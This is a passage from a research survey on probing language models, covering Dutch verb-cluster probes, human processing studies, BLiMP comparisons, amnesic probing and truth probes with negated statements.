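Both probes learned from the same kind of data, yet the one on BERTje scored 14 points higher on raising. The vectors must therefore differ in what a probe can extract from them, so the habit cannot come only from the probe's training.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds also changed the words of sentences while keeping their structure, and the probe's predictions agreed only 63% to 68.4% of the time. A probe that had found the structure would be almost perfectly consistent on raising, but so would one that always chose the nearest noun or always used crossed pairing. The low figures are therefore evidence against any simple positional rule as a full explanation. The choice of words evidently influenced the predictions, perhaps because some nouns are more typical subjects of a given verb, which is the same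 problem that nonsense sentences expose in English.

In a further test, which they call one-shot, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds fine-tuned the language models together with the probes. Because this changes the model's own weights, a correct answer may come from something the model has just learned, and crossed pairing is a short rule that a network might learn quickly. An improvement would show that the architecture can represent crossing links, but not that the model had already learned them from Dutch text. A useful control would be to give the same training to a network with random weights. If the pretrained model improved much faster, its earlier training had probably given it something useful for the task.

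### What else grows with depth

The decline from 92.2% to 23% may not be due to crossing dependencies alone, because several things get harder at the same time. In a raising clause with $n$ nouns followed by $n$ verbs, every verb is exactly $n$ units away from its subject if each noun phrase counts as one unit. Every pair of subject arcs also crosses, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ crossings.

| Nouns and verbs | Chance (%) | Distance from subject to verb | Crossings |
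|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 and 6 | 17 | 6 | 15 |

Each extra verb adds another wrong candidate, more crossings, and more distance between every verb and its subject. Distance alone can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy, as Diego-Simón and colleagues showed using English sentences with filler adverbs. The effect might be smaller here, because their probe had to build a tree and could attach the verb to an adverb, while this probe chooses only among nouns. Distance is still a serious alternative explanation for the decline.

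One could separate the effect of distance from that of crossing by adding words that create no new subjects or crossings. For example, an adverb between the nouns and the verbs of a two-verb clause lengthens both links but leaves only one crossing. A noun in a prepositional phrase adds a candidate without adding a crossing. If these additions lowered accuracy as much as another verb does, crossing would explain little of the decline.

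A nested version of the suite would be the most direct comparison, but Kogkalidis and Wijnholds did not build one. German is the obvious source, since its clusters express the same meanings with the verbs in reverse order. The average distance would even be the same. In the nested order, the innermost noun and verb are 1 unit apart, the next pair 3 units, and so on up to $2n - 1$, so the total is

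$$1 + 3 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2,$$

which is also the total for $n$ crossing links of length $n$. But the distances are not equally distributed. A nested clause always contains one adjacent pair, which any probe should find, and one pair that is much further apart than in Dutch, so the scores would have to be compared verb by verb.

German adds a complication because its nouns often show their case, which can reveal the verb they go with. In *Hans hat Peter den Kindern schwimmen helfen sehen* ("Hans has seen Peter help the children swim"), the dative *den Kindern* goes with *helfen*, which requires a dative. A careful suite would use verbs that take the accusative and nouns like *die Frau* and *das Kind*, which look the same as subjects and direct objects. The comparison would also need a single multilingual model, because differences between separate Dutch and German models could otherwise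 explain a difference in scores.

Dutch also has an easier construction that can serve as a control. Yadav and colleagues pair *Timo heeft de atleet de marathon zien lopen* ("Timo saw the athlete run the marathon") with *Timo heeft gezien dat de atleet de marathon liep* ("Timo saw that the athlete ran the marathon"). The paraphrase has the same nouns and almost the same meaning, but each subject is in its own clause. It is still not trivial, because a nearest-noun rule would wrongly pick *marathon* as the subject of *liep*. If a probe did well on generated paraphrases and badly on the corresponding verb-cluster sentences, neither the small vocabulary nor the oddity of generated sentences could explain the difference.

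### How people cope with crossing and nesting

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds did not test people, so it is unclear what score a competent Dutch speaker would get at depth 6. The earlier research on human listeners is useful here, though it used other sentences and tasks.

In *Crossed and Nested Dependencies in German and Dutch*, Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986) played recorded sentences to native speakers, who rated how hard each was to understand, from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult). Level 1 sentences had no embedding, and each further level added a verb. Because German speakers disagree about whether the last verb should be an infinitive or a participle, two groups of Germans heard different versions. The figures in brackets show how much harder the sentences were than paraphrases without a verb cluster.

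| Level | Dutch | German, infinitive | German, participle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 (+0.23) | 2.77 (+0.75) | 2.63 (+0.27) |
| 3 | 5.42 (+1.36) | 6.16 (+2.03) | 5.81 (+1.96) |
| 4 | 7.66 (+1.72) | 8.26 (+2.37) | 7.66 (+2.04) |

People found the crossing order of Dutch easier than the nested order of German from level 3 onwards, even though crossing requires a more powerful grammar. At level 4, Dutch speakers already rated sentences in their own language close to the difficult end of the scale.

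Bach and colleagues also asked questions such as "What did the student do?" after the sentences at levels 2 and 3. At level 3, the Dutch did better than either German group. All three groups had the most trouble with the middle noun. The Dutch were best on the last noun, whose verb ends the sentence, and made no more errors on it than with the paraphrase.

Bach and colleagues attributed the Dutch advantage to the order of the verbs. In Dutch, the highest verb comes first, so listeners can attach each later verb to a structure they have already started. In German, the innermost verb comes first, so a listener can understand that the children swim but must remember this before knowing how it fits into the sentence.

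Yadav and colleagues prefer an explanation based on distance. In their Dutch sentences with three verbs, no link was longer than four words, while in German the auxiliary *hat* ("has") was six words away from its verb at the end of the sentence. Dros (2018), in *Not another book on Verb Raising*, shows how much this explanation depends on which links are counted. If only the links between nouns and verbs count, the average distance is the same in both orders, so distance predicts no difference.

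Newer experiments by Yadav and colleagues confirmed the main finding, but not all of its details. Participants read sentences, rated their difficulty from 0 to 100, and picked the true statement out of four. In the first experiment they could read for as long as they liked, and in the second the words appeared one at a time at a fixed pace. German clusters were harder than Dutch ones in both experiments, relative to the paraphrases. With a third verb, though, the gap between the languages narrowed in the first experiment and widened in the second. The table shows the percentages of correct choices calculated from the regression estimates, where chance is 25%.

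| Reading | Dutch, two verbs | Dutch, three verbs | German, two verbs | German, three verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At their own pace | 94 | 86 | 93 | 91 |
| At a fixed pace | 91 | 65 | 93 | 67 |

The two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy. Both were very good with two verbs but considerably worse with three under time pressure.

These results weaken the evidence from the deepest sentences in the Dutch suite. If people struggle with four verbs, a language model trained on what people write has hardly any examples of longer clusters and little need to handle them. At the rate Yadav and colleagues found, BERTje's training text of 2.4 billion tokens would have contained perhaps one or two of the three-verb sequences they counted, although other combinations of verbs would add more. The fall to 23% at depth 6 is therefore compatible with the model knowing Dutch about as well as its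 speakers do.

The shallower sentences are more informative because people can understand them. Dutch readers with enough time chose the right statement 86% of the time for three-verb clusters. If a probe's accuracy on these clauses is well below that of people, the failure can't be excused on the grounds that people find them too hard as well. A fair comparison would require people and the probe to answer the same question about the same sentences, because choosing one of four statements is a different task from naming the subject of every verb.

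One could also compare where in the clause people and probes make errors. A probe that relies on the nearest noun should do well on the last verb and equally badly on all earlier ones. People had the most trouble in the middle of the clause and did fairly well at the beginning. If a probe also made most of its errors in the middle, its results would be more likely to reflect a real but limited ability to follow the structure.

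### Natural training sentences and generated test sentences

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds trained the probe on Lassy and tested it on generated sentences, so it could not learn the answers from the test material. But the two sets differ in much more than crossing dependencies. Lassy's sentences come from real texts with a large vocabulary and varied structures. The generated ones repeat a few words and pile up noun phrases in a way that almost never occurs in real texts.

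The Dutch experiment has no control like the one in Kunz and Kuhlmann's extrapolation splits, where the probe also trained on hard items. The vectors may therefore link each verb in a cluster to its subject, but in a direction that the probe did not need to learn when it trained on simple clauses.

A control arm would have to avoid teaching the probe to count. One way is to train it on Lassy plus generated sentences from several constructions, so that no single pairing rule fits them all, and then test it on an unseen construction. Control verbs would be particularly useful in the training data, because the same order of nouns and verbs can have different correct pairings. If the probe then scored high on raising, that would be good evidence that the vectors already contained the links. A low score would be much harder to attribute to unfamiliar sentences.

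The experiment's strongest result is that a probe can find 97.6% of the subjects in natural Dutch and still miss more than half of the subjects in sentences that don't favour simple cues. The score on the Lassy treebank is therefore not evidence that BERTje represents subjects in every construction of Dutch. The claim that BERTje has not learned crossing dependencies is less secure, because distance, the number of nouns, the unusual sentences and the probe's training could each explain part of the drop in accuracy.

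### Tests since 2022

BERTje and RobBERT are small and old by present standards, but later research has only partly switched to other models. *Noun Phrase and Verb Phrase Ellipsis in Dutch* (Haagen, Dona and colleagues, 2022) still uses BERTje but studies a different construction, ellipsis, in which a sentence leaves out a phrase that the reader has to recover from the context.

BLiMP-NL covers far more of Dutch grammar. It contains 8,400 minimal pairs, each consisting of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The 84 types of pair include one for crossing dependencies:

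- *Oscar heeft de athleet de marathon **zien lopen** afgelopen weekend* (grammatical)
- *Oscar heeft de athleet de marathon **lopen zien** afgelopen weekend* (ungrammatical)

Almost all the models handled this type perfectly, and Suijkerbuijk and colleagues advise leaving it out of model comparisons because it is too easy. BERTje and a Dutch GPT-2 tied for the highest overall score, ahead of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

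This result is compatible with the low probe scores because the two tests measure different things. The ungrammatical sentence has its verbs in the German order, so the models have clearly learned that Dutch puts *zien* before *lopen*. A model could learn that *zien* comes before the infinitive that goes with it from the thousands of two-verb clusters in ordinary text, without identifying who is running. A model that treated Oscar as the runner would pass just as easily.

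The test is also narrow. It has 100 pairs of this type, ten written by hand and 90 generated with GPT-3.5 and checked by people. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues note that the sentences within each type are very similar in length and structure. People also find two-verb clusters easier than longer ones. Still, the result rules out one explanation of the probe's failure, that the models had never learned the word order of Dutch clusters.

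Artificial languages let researchers control a model's training data. El-Naggar and colleagues trained networks of about 200,000 parameters on 70,000 short sentences per language, and compared networks with a built-in stack to the same networks without one. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 33 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely words. The table gives averages over the 32 languages.

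| Network | Short sentences | Crossing plus a relative clause | Crossing plus nested relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 33 | 377 | 539 |
| Simple recurrent network with a stack | 33 | 299 | 438 |
| LSTM | 33 | 277 | 523 |
| LSTM with a stack | 33 | 364 | 772 |
| Transformer | 33 | 287 | 420 |
| Transformer with a stack | 33 | 290 | 423 |

The stack in these rows is the simpler of the two that El-Naggar and colleagues tried. It helped the simple recurrent network, hurt the LSTM and made almost no difference to the transformer, the architecture of BERTje and RobBERT. Transformers without a stack also became far worse at predicting the complex crossing sentences, so a memory that favours nesting cannot be the cause.

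But the experiment shares a weakness with the Dutch suite. The harder sentences are longer and contain relative clauses as well as crossing links, and El-Naggar and colleagues did not include a matching set without crossing. High perplexity also does not show whether a model connects the wrong noun to a verb. Every noun in these languages is marked for its role, a clue that Dutch nouns lack. Repeated training runs of the same network sometimes gave very different results, so small differences between the rows mean little.

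Large recent models have so far been tested on other difficult sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and five families of models on seven demanding structures. GPT-5 answered 46.8% of questions correctly on garden-path sentences, which at first lead readers into a wrong analysis, and 93.7% on the other structures. The higher score makes it plausible that current models would also understand Dutch clusters of two or three verbs, but BLiMP-NL's word-order test cannot confirm this.

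Yadav and colleagues have published materials that could be used for a better test: their Dutch and German sentences, the paraphrases, the four statements that go with each, and the participants' answers. A multilingual model could answer the same questions, and a probe could look for each verb's subject in the model's activations for the same sentences. If the model chose the right statement but the probe picked the wrong noun, the probe would have missed information that the model had.

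## Whether probe scores predict a model's grammatical behaviour

If probe scores measure grammatical knowledge, models with higher scores should also be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Agarwal and colleagues found hardly any such relation in their 32 models. How much this counts against probes depends partly on how well telling such sentences apart measures knowledge of grammar.

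### Minimal pairs in BLiMP

That test was BLiMP, the English test on which BLiMP-NL is based. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 datasets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. As in the Dutch test, a model must give the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows percentage accuracies for some of the phenomena. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four words before it, using counts from a large corpus.

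| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | *Many girls insulted themselves* | *Many girls insulted herself* | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | *These casseroles disgust Kayla* | *These casseroles disgusts Kayla* | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | *Aaron broke the unicycle* | *Aaron broken the unicycle* | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
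| Filler–gap | *Brett knew what many waiters find* | *Brett knew that many waiters find* | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | *Which bikes is John fixing?* | *Which is John fixing bikes?* | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 datasets | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Linguists wrote a template for each BLiMP dataset, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. Warstadt and colleagues concluded from the 5-gram model's poor results that short word sequences are probably not enough to solve BLiMP. They also warned against treating a high score as proof of human-like knowledge. In the filler–gap datasets, for example, models mostly succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a required gap, but failed when it contained a gap where none was allowed.

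### The comparison across models

Agarwal and colleagues chose models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including several versions each of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They trained three probes on Penn Treebank sentences, using dependency trees that a parser had produced:

- the structural probe;
- an orthogonal variant, which rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension separately;
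- a head-word probe, which picks the word that each word depends on.

Before training the probe, they subtracted the model's context-free vector for each word to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. For each model, they chose the layer with the best treebank score and applied the probe to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair.

This gives two numbers per model, its average probe score $x$ and its BLiMP accuracy $y$. A regression finds the straight line that best fits the 32 points:

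$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta_1$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is the part of a model's accuracy that the line misses. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation. Adjusted $R^2$ estimates how much of the variation between models the line accounts for, and can fall slightly below zero.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
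|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| GloVe control (explained below) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

According to the first row, a model whose UUAS is ten points higher would be only 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero.

### The GloVe control probe

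Even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because a model with better vectors overall might do well on both tests without its choices between sentences depending on anything the probe reads. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that needs good vectors but no syntax. It learns to recover the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which do not depend on context and lie close together for words with similar meanings. They used only pairs of words with the same part-of-speech tag, so that the control probe could not gain from using information about word classes. This control differs from selectivity, which concerns how much a probe can memorise.

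A test of whether the control probe ignores context used ten very different sentences for each of 500 words. In every model, a word's vectors varied between sentences, but they hardly varied after the control probe had mapped them.

The control probe predicts BLiMP accuracy about as well as the structural probe does. When Agarwal and colleagues put both probes' scores into one regression, the slope for the structural probe fell from 0.133 to 0.109.

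They also ran the regressions separately for 13 grammatical phenomena, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement gave a significant result, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal one. They advise caution about this result because the control probe, which ignores syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular forms just as well (0.299). They argue that one isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that syntax explains the behaviour.

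That comparison is not entirely fair, because choosing *broke* over *broken* depends largely on knowing the words, so a probe for word meanings might predict it for good reason. The control probe also did not predict anaphor agreement, and including it left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged (0.165 and 0.168).

A better reason for doubt is that the one phenomenon the probes predicted, anaphor agreement, requires very little syntax in the test items. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that BLiMP's anaphor sentences have only one noun before *himself* or *themselves*. A model can pass by matching the pronoun to that noun, without working out the sentence's structure.

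### Looking for the link that matters

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the structural probe found the *critical edge*, the link that should determine the choice between the two sentences. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, this is the link between *prints* and *aggravate*, because the verb must agree with *prints* and not with the attractor *vase*. They used four difficult datasets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on filler–gap sentences, and kept only pairs where the treebank's scheme links the relevant words directly, which left 236 to 972 pairs per dataset.

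The researchers counted a match when the probe found the link and the model chose the right sentence of the pair, or when both failed. In three of the four datasets, the match rate was between 40% and 60% for most models. They concluded that whether the probe finds the link does not predict whether the model succeeds on the pair.

But the match rate depends heavily on how often each of the two succeeds. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the probe finds the link in 40:

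| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the link | 40 | 0 |
| Probe misses the link | 40 | 20 |

In this invented case, the model is right every time the probe finds the link, and only two times out of three when it does not. Yet the match rate is 60%, the highest possible given how often the probe and the model each succeed. If their successes were unrelated, it would be 44%. A match rate between 40% and 60% could therefore mean no relation or quite a strong one. Comparing the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe did and did not find the link would show whether they are related.

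In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's UUAS on sentences from pairs it got right with its UUAS on sentences from pairs it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right in only 8 of the 67 datasets. Since one misplaced subject barely changes UUAS, this test could easily miss a real relation.

### What a missing correlation shows

The main regression includes only 32 models, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between structural probe scores and BLiMP accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the models are different sizes of the same design and so are not independent.

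The real differences between the models are also small enough for noise to hide much of any correlation. Agarwal and colleagues used each model's best layer, so even a model with low scores in its other layers could do well. T5 with 3 billion parameters did, scoring above 0.7. The best scores of the five models that Vigneaux and colleagues tested were within about five points of each other. Warstadt and colleagues had tested four sizes of GPT-2 on BLiMP, all of which are among the 32 models, and their overall accuracies were within about a point of 84%.

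Some of the noise may come from how sentences are scored. Models that read from left to right give a sentence's probability directly. For the other models, Agarwal and colleagues added up the probability of each word given all the rest. This score may not suit the three ELECTRA models in this group, because they learned to spot replaced words instead of predicting missing ones.

There is also little reason to expect probe scores to predict grammatical behaviour for every phenomenon. A model could represent which words belong together without representing that *broken* is a participle or that *boast* rarely takes a person as its object. The results for subject–verb agreement and filler–gap sentences are more informative because these phenomena do depend on links between words. For both, the structural probe's slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

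But BLiMP accuracy, like a probe score, can be high when the model has not learned the structure. In four of the six subject–verb datasets, the subject stands directly before the verb. In all six, it is the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each BLiMP dataset, based on features such as word positions and endings. The rules averaged 84.35%, slightly more than GPT-2's original score, and scored perfectly on 14 datasets. The rules had an unfair advantage because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote them, but the results still show that BLiMP accuracy is not a pure measure of syntax.

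Agarwal and colleagues call tests such as BLiMP the gold standard, which seems too generous. Their results support the narrower claim that nobody should use a model's UUAS to judge how well it will tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. We cannot tell from them whether the probe, BLiMP or both fail to measure syntax. It would help to repeat the comparison on agreement sentences where the subject is not always the first noun.

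### A probe for grammaticality

A probe can also look for grammaticality directly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They took the vector of the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop, and averaged these vectors separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The difference between the two averages,

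$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}},$$

is a direction in the vector space. The further a new sentence's vector lies in this direction, the more grammatical it is according to the probe.

The probe's direction was computed from 1,600 sentences that linguists had written for articles and a textbook, and then tested on BLiMP. The probe could not have learned the patterns of BLiMP's templates, because none of its training sentences came from them. The probe did better than one with shuffled labels on 13% of the datasets for the smallest model and on 94% for the largest.

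Li and Kim then compared the probe with the models' own probabilities on the same minimal pairs. Probability did clearly better in the small models, by up to 13.4 points. The gap shrank with model size, and in some models the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points. The probe did better for nearly every model on some datasets, while probability did on others.

The probe might detect only how probable a sentence is. Li and Kim tested this by computing the direction from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. Testing the probe on implausible sentences instead of plausible ones lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

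These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. A grammaticality probe is trained to detect the distinction that BLiMP tests, while a structural probe is trained to recover sentence structure, which might help a model make that distinction. Li and Kim note that nobody has yet connected their direction to representations of sentence structure. One way to look for a connection would be to check whether structural probes fail on the sentences that this direction classifies as ungrammatical.

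Some of the grammatical information in the vectors may not reach the output probabilities, or it may reach them but be outweighed by the frequency of particular words. The probe was also trained on 1,600 labelled examples, which were not used to compute the output probabilities.

### Evidence from the wider literature

Published studies also show a difference between probe results and behaviour. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers for their review. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, such as quantifiers and the choice between *him* and *himself*. But probing studies reported success about equally often for all kinds of phenomena.

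Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as a further sign that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are or how the model uses them. The comparison is rough because they recorded each study's reported result only as success, mixed or failure. With so many reported successes, differences between phenomena are hard to see. They also found that models that do well on one BLiMP phenomenon tend to do well on the others, so it is important to control for the general quality of the vectors.

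The evidence also comes from a narrow range of languages and models. Of the articles in the review, 69% tested only English, and 91% included it. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Outside benchmarks, accuracy rose by about seven points with each step up a scale of a language's digital resources. A relation between probe scores and behaviour in English may not hold in other languages.

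### Properties that a model has no reason to use

Probe scores may also fail to predict behaviour because the model does not use what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created such a case by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help the networks choose an answer. They repeated this with only singular subjects, and again with only singular objects.

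They then probed the networks for these properties on other sentences, where both values of each property occurred. For one LSTM, a probe identified the tense correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Across all networks and all three properties, scores after the restricted training ranged from 72% to 83%, where chance is 50%. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so memorised words do not explain the scores.

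Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with, which already reflected how people use each word. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe scores for tense fell to between 61% and 63%. The scores remained above chance and about the same whether or not the training sentences had mixed tenses.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings, which did not help with the task. A probe could still identify the strings containing a *c* well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

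These experiments show that a network can keep information that doesn't help with its task. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in language models. Using tense and number helps a model like BERT to predict many words, but it did not help these networks with their task. The networks were also much smaller and simpler than BERT.

### Removing a property from the vectors

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the model's vectors and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how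 well it still predicted the words.

Any damage to the vectors might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives percentages. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right, largely because it could see them in the input.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
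|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show information that a probe can read easily but that BERT apparently does not use in its last layer. A probe can find most phrase boundaries, yet BERT predicts words about as well without them. When the words were blanked out, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter.

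The study found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property. But with only six properties, even a fairly strong correlation would not have been significant.

The first row shows a weakness of the method. BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number of random directions does nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection finds one direction per label by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for all the others. LEACE removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the labels, while changing the vectors as little as possible. The next table shows the results for the types of dependency links.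 Before any removal, the model gets 94.1% of words right.

| Method | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal | Words right with true labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes (the 2020 method) | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |

With the old method, random removal lowered performance more than targeted removal did, so the result was no evidence that BERT uses the types of links. With the new methods, targeted removal lowered performance by 7 to 15 points and random removal by less than one. This is much better evidence that the removed directions matter for predicting words.

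The last column is a check on whether the methods removed too much other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels back and trained the output layer further. With both new methods, accuracy ended up higher than before the removal. The labels evidently reveal something about the words themselves, so they could also make up for other information that was lost.

Precise removal still doesn't show that BERT uses syntax. The methods use ordinary treebank text to learn which directions to remove, and in that text the type of a link correlates closely with the class of the word. Removing information about links therefore also removes much of the information about word classes. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the 12 basic parts of speech, accuracy fell most on determiners and conjunctions, and did not fall on verbs with either new method. Part of the loss of 7 to 15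 points may likewise come from losing the difference between *the* and other kinds of words. Removing word classes first, then link types, would show how much of the damage depends on the links.

Altering a property can be more informative than removing it, because researchers can then predict what the model will do instead. Graichen and colleagues report that Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for the parts of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, that handle subject–verb agreement. When they shifted the activations of these parts for Spanish sentences towards those for English sentences, the model changed the number of the verb it predicted. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened in a model at all. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker, Qian and Levy could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways by altering what a probe had found, but not consistently across models and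 probes.

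## The same confound in probes for truth and for benchmark contamination

Researchers also probe for properties other than grammar, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model saw a test question during training. These probes can have the same confound as probes for syntax, though the misleading cues are different.

### Truth probes and negated statements

A truth probe takes the vector at or near the end of a statement and labels the statement true or false. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. Examples are *Tripoli is a city in Libya* (true) and *The hyena has a freshwater habitat* (false). They tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about that topic. Accuracy was still fairly high.

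*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. The original datasets contained few negated statements, so Levinstein and Herrmann made some, such as *The earth doesn't orbit the sun*. Negating a statement reverses its truth but changes little else. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing scores about 50.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
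|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Scientific facts, negated, after extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated, after extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe that ignored the word *not* would get a negated fact right only when it got the original wrong, which happened 17% to 19% of the time. A probe that labelled every negated statement false would score about 50%. The probes scored 37% to 41%, so neither rule fully describes what they had learned. Their labels matched the truth well only for statements without *not*.

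The extra training added the original versions of the test statements, together with negated statements about the other subject. It helped surprisingly little and may have partly backfired, because a probe that has memorised *The earth orbits the sun* as true will tend to label the negation true as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this effect with classifiers whose only input is the words of a statement. One was trained on statements about which country a city is in and scored 35% on the same statements with *not* inserted, because every city–country pair it had memorised now had the opposite label.

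On most truth datasets, these text-only classifiers scored close to 50% in ordinary tests, as expected, since nothing in the wording of *Tripoli is a city in Libya* shows that it is true. The shortcut in the original data therefore probably comes from what the language model has learned about the words. For example, if the vectors record that *Tripoli* and *Libya* often occur together, a probe can use this to label affirmative statements, but it will mislabel negated ones.

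Even a probe that beats a text-only classifier may not usefully tell true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* also covers published probes with this problem, which were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on statements about which is smaller. The text-only classifier got 0% right, a probe on a model with 13 billion parameters got 7%, and one on a model with 70 billion got 55%.

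### Probes trained without labels

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no true or false labels. The probe receives a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, gives each a probability $p$ of being true, and trains to minimise

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every affirmative statement and 0.03 to every negated one makes both terms nearly zero, without any information about truth.

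The probes on the last layer learned almost exactly this. They gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and their accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the vectors of the two groups separately, but the correction failed on these sentences. At layer 52, the probes satisfied the formula in some other way, and their accuracy was 50%.

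Levinstein and Herrmann list other rival cues besides negation. A probe might detect whether a sentence is both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, whether most people believe it, or whether textbooks contain it. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no dataset can exclude all of these cues, because researchers need statements they can label with confidence. But some of the cues are easier to exclude than this suggests. For example, researchers can test a probe on common misconceptions, which many people believe but which researchers can often agree are false.

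### Where a truth probe held up

Newer results on negation are more favourable. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of four models. The training statements were of the form *The city of Paris is in France*, and the test included negated ones such as *The city of Paris is not in Australia*. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round gives 0.

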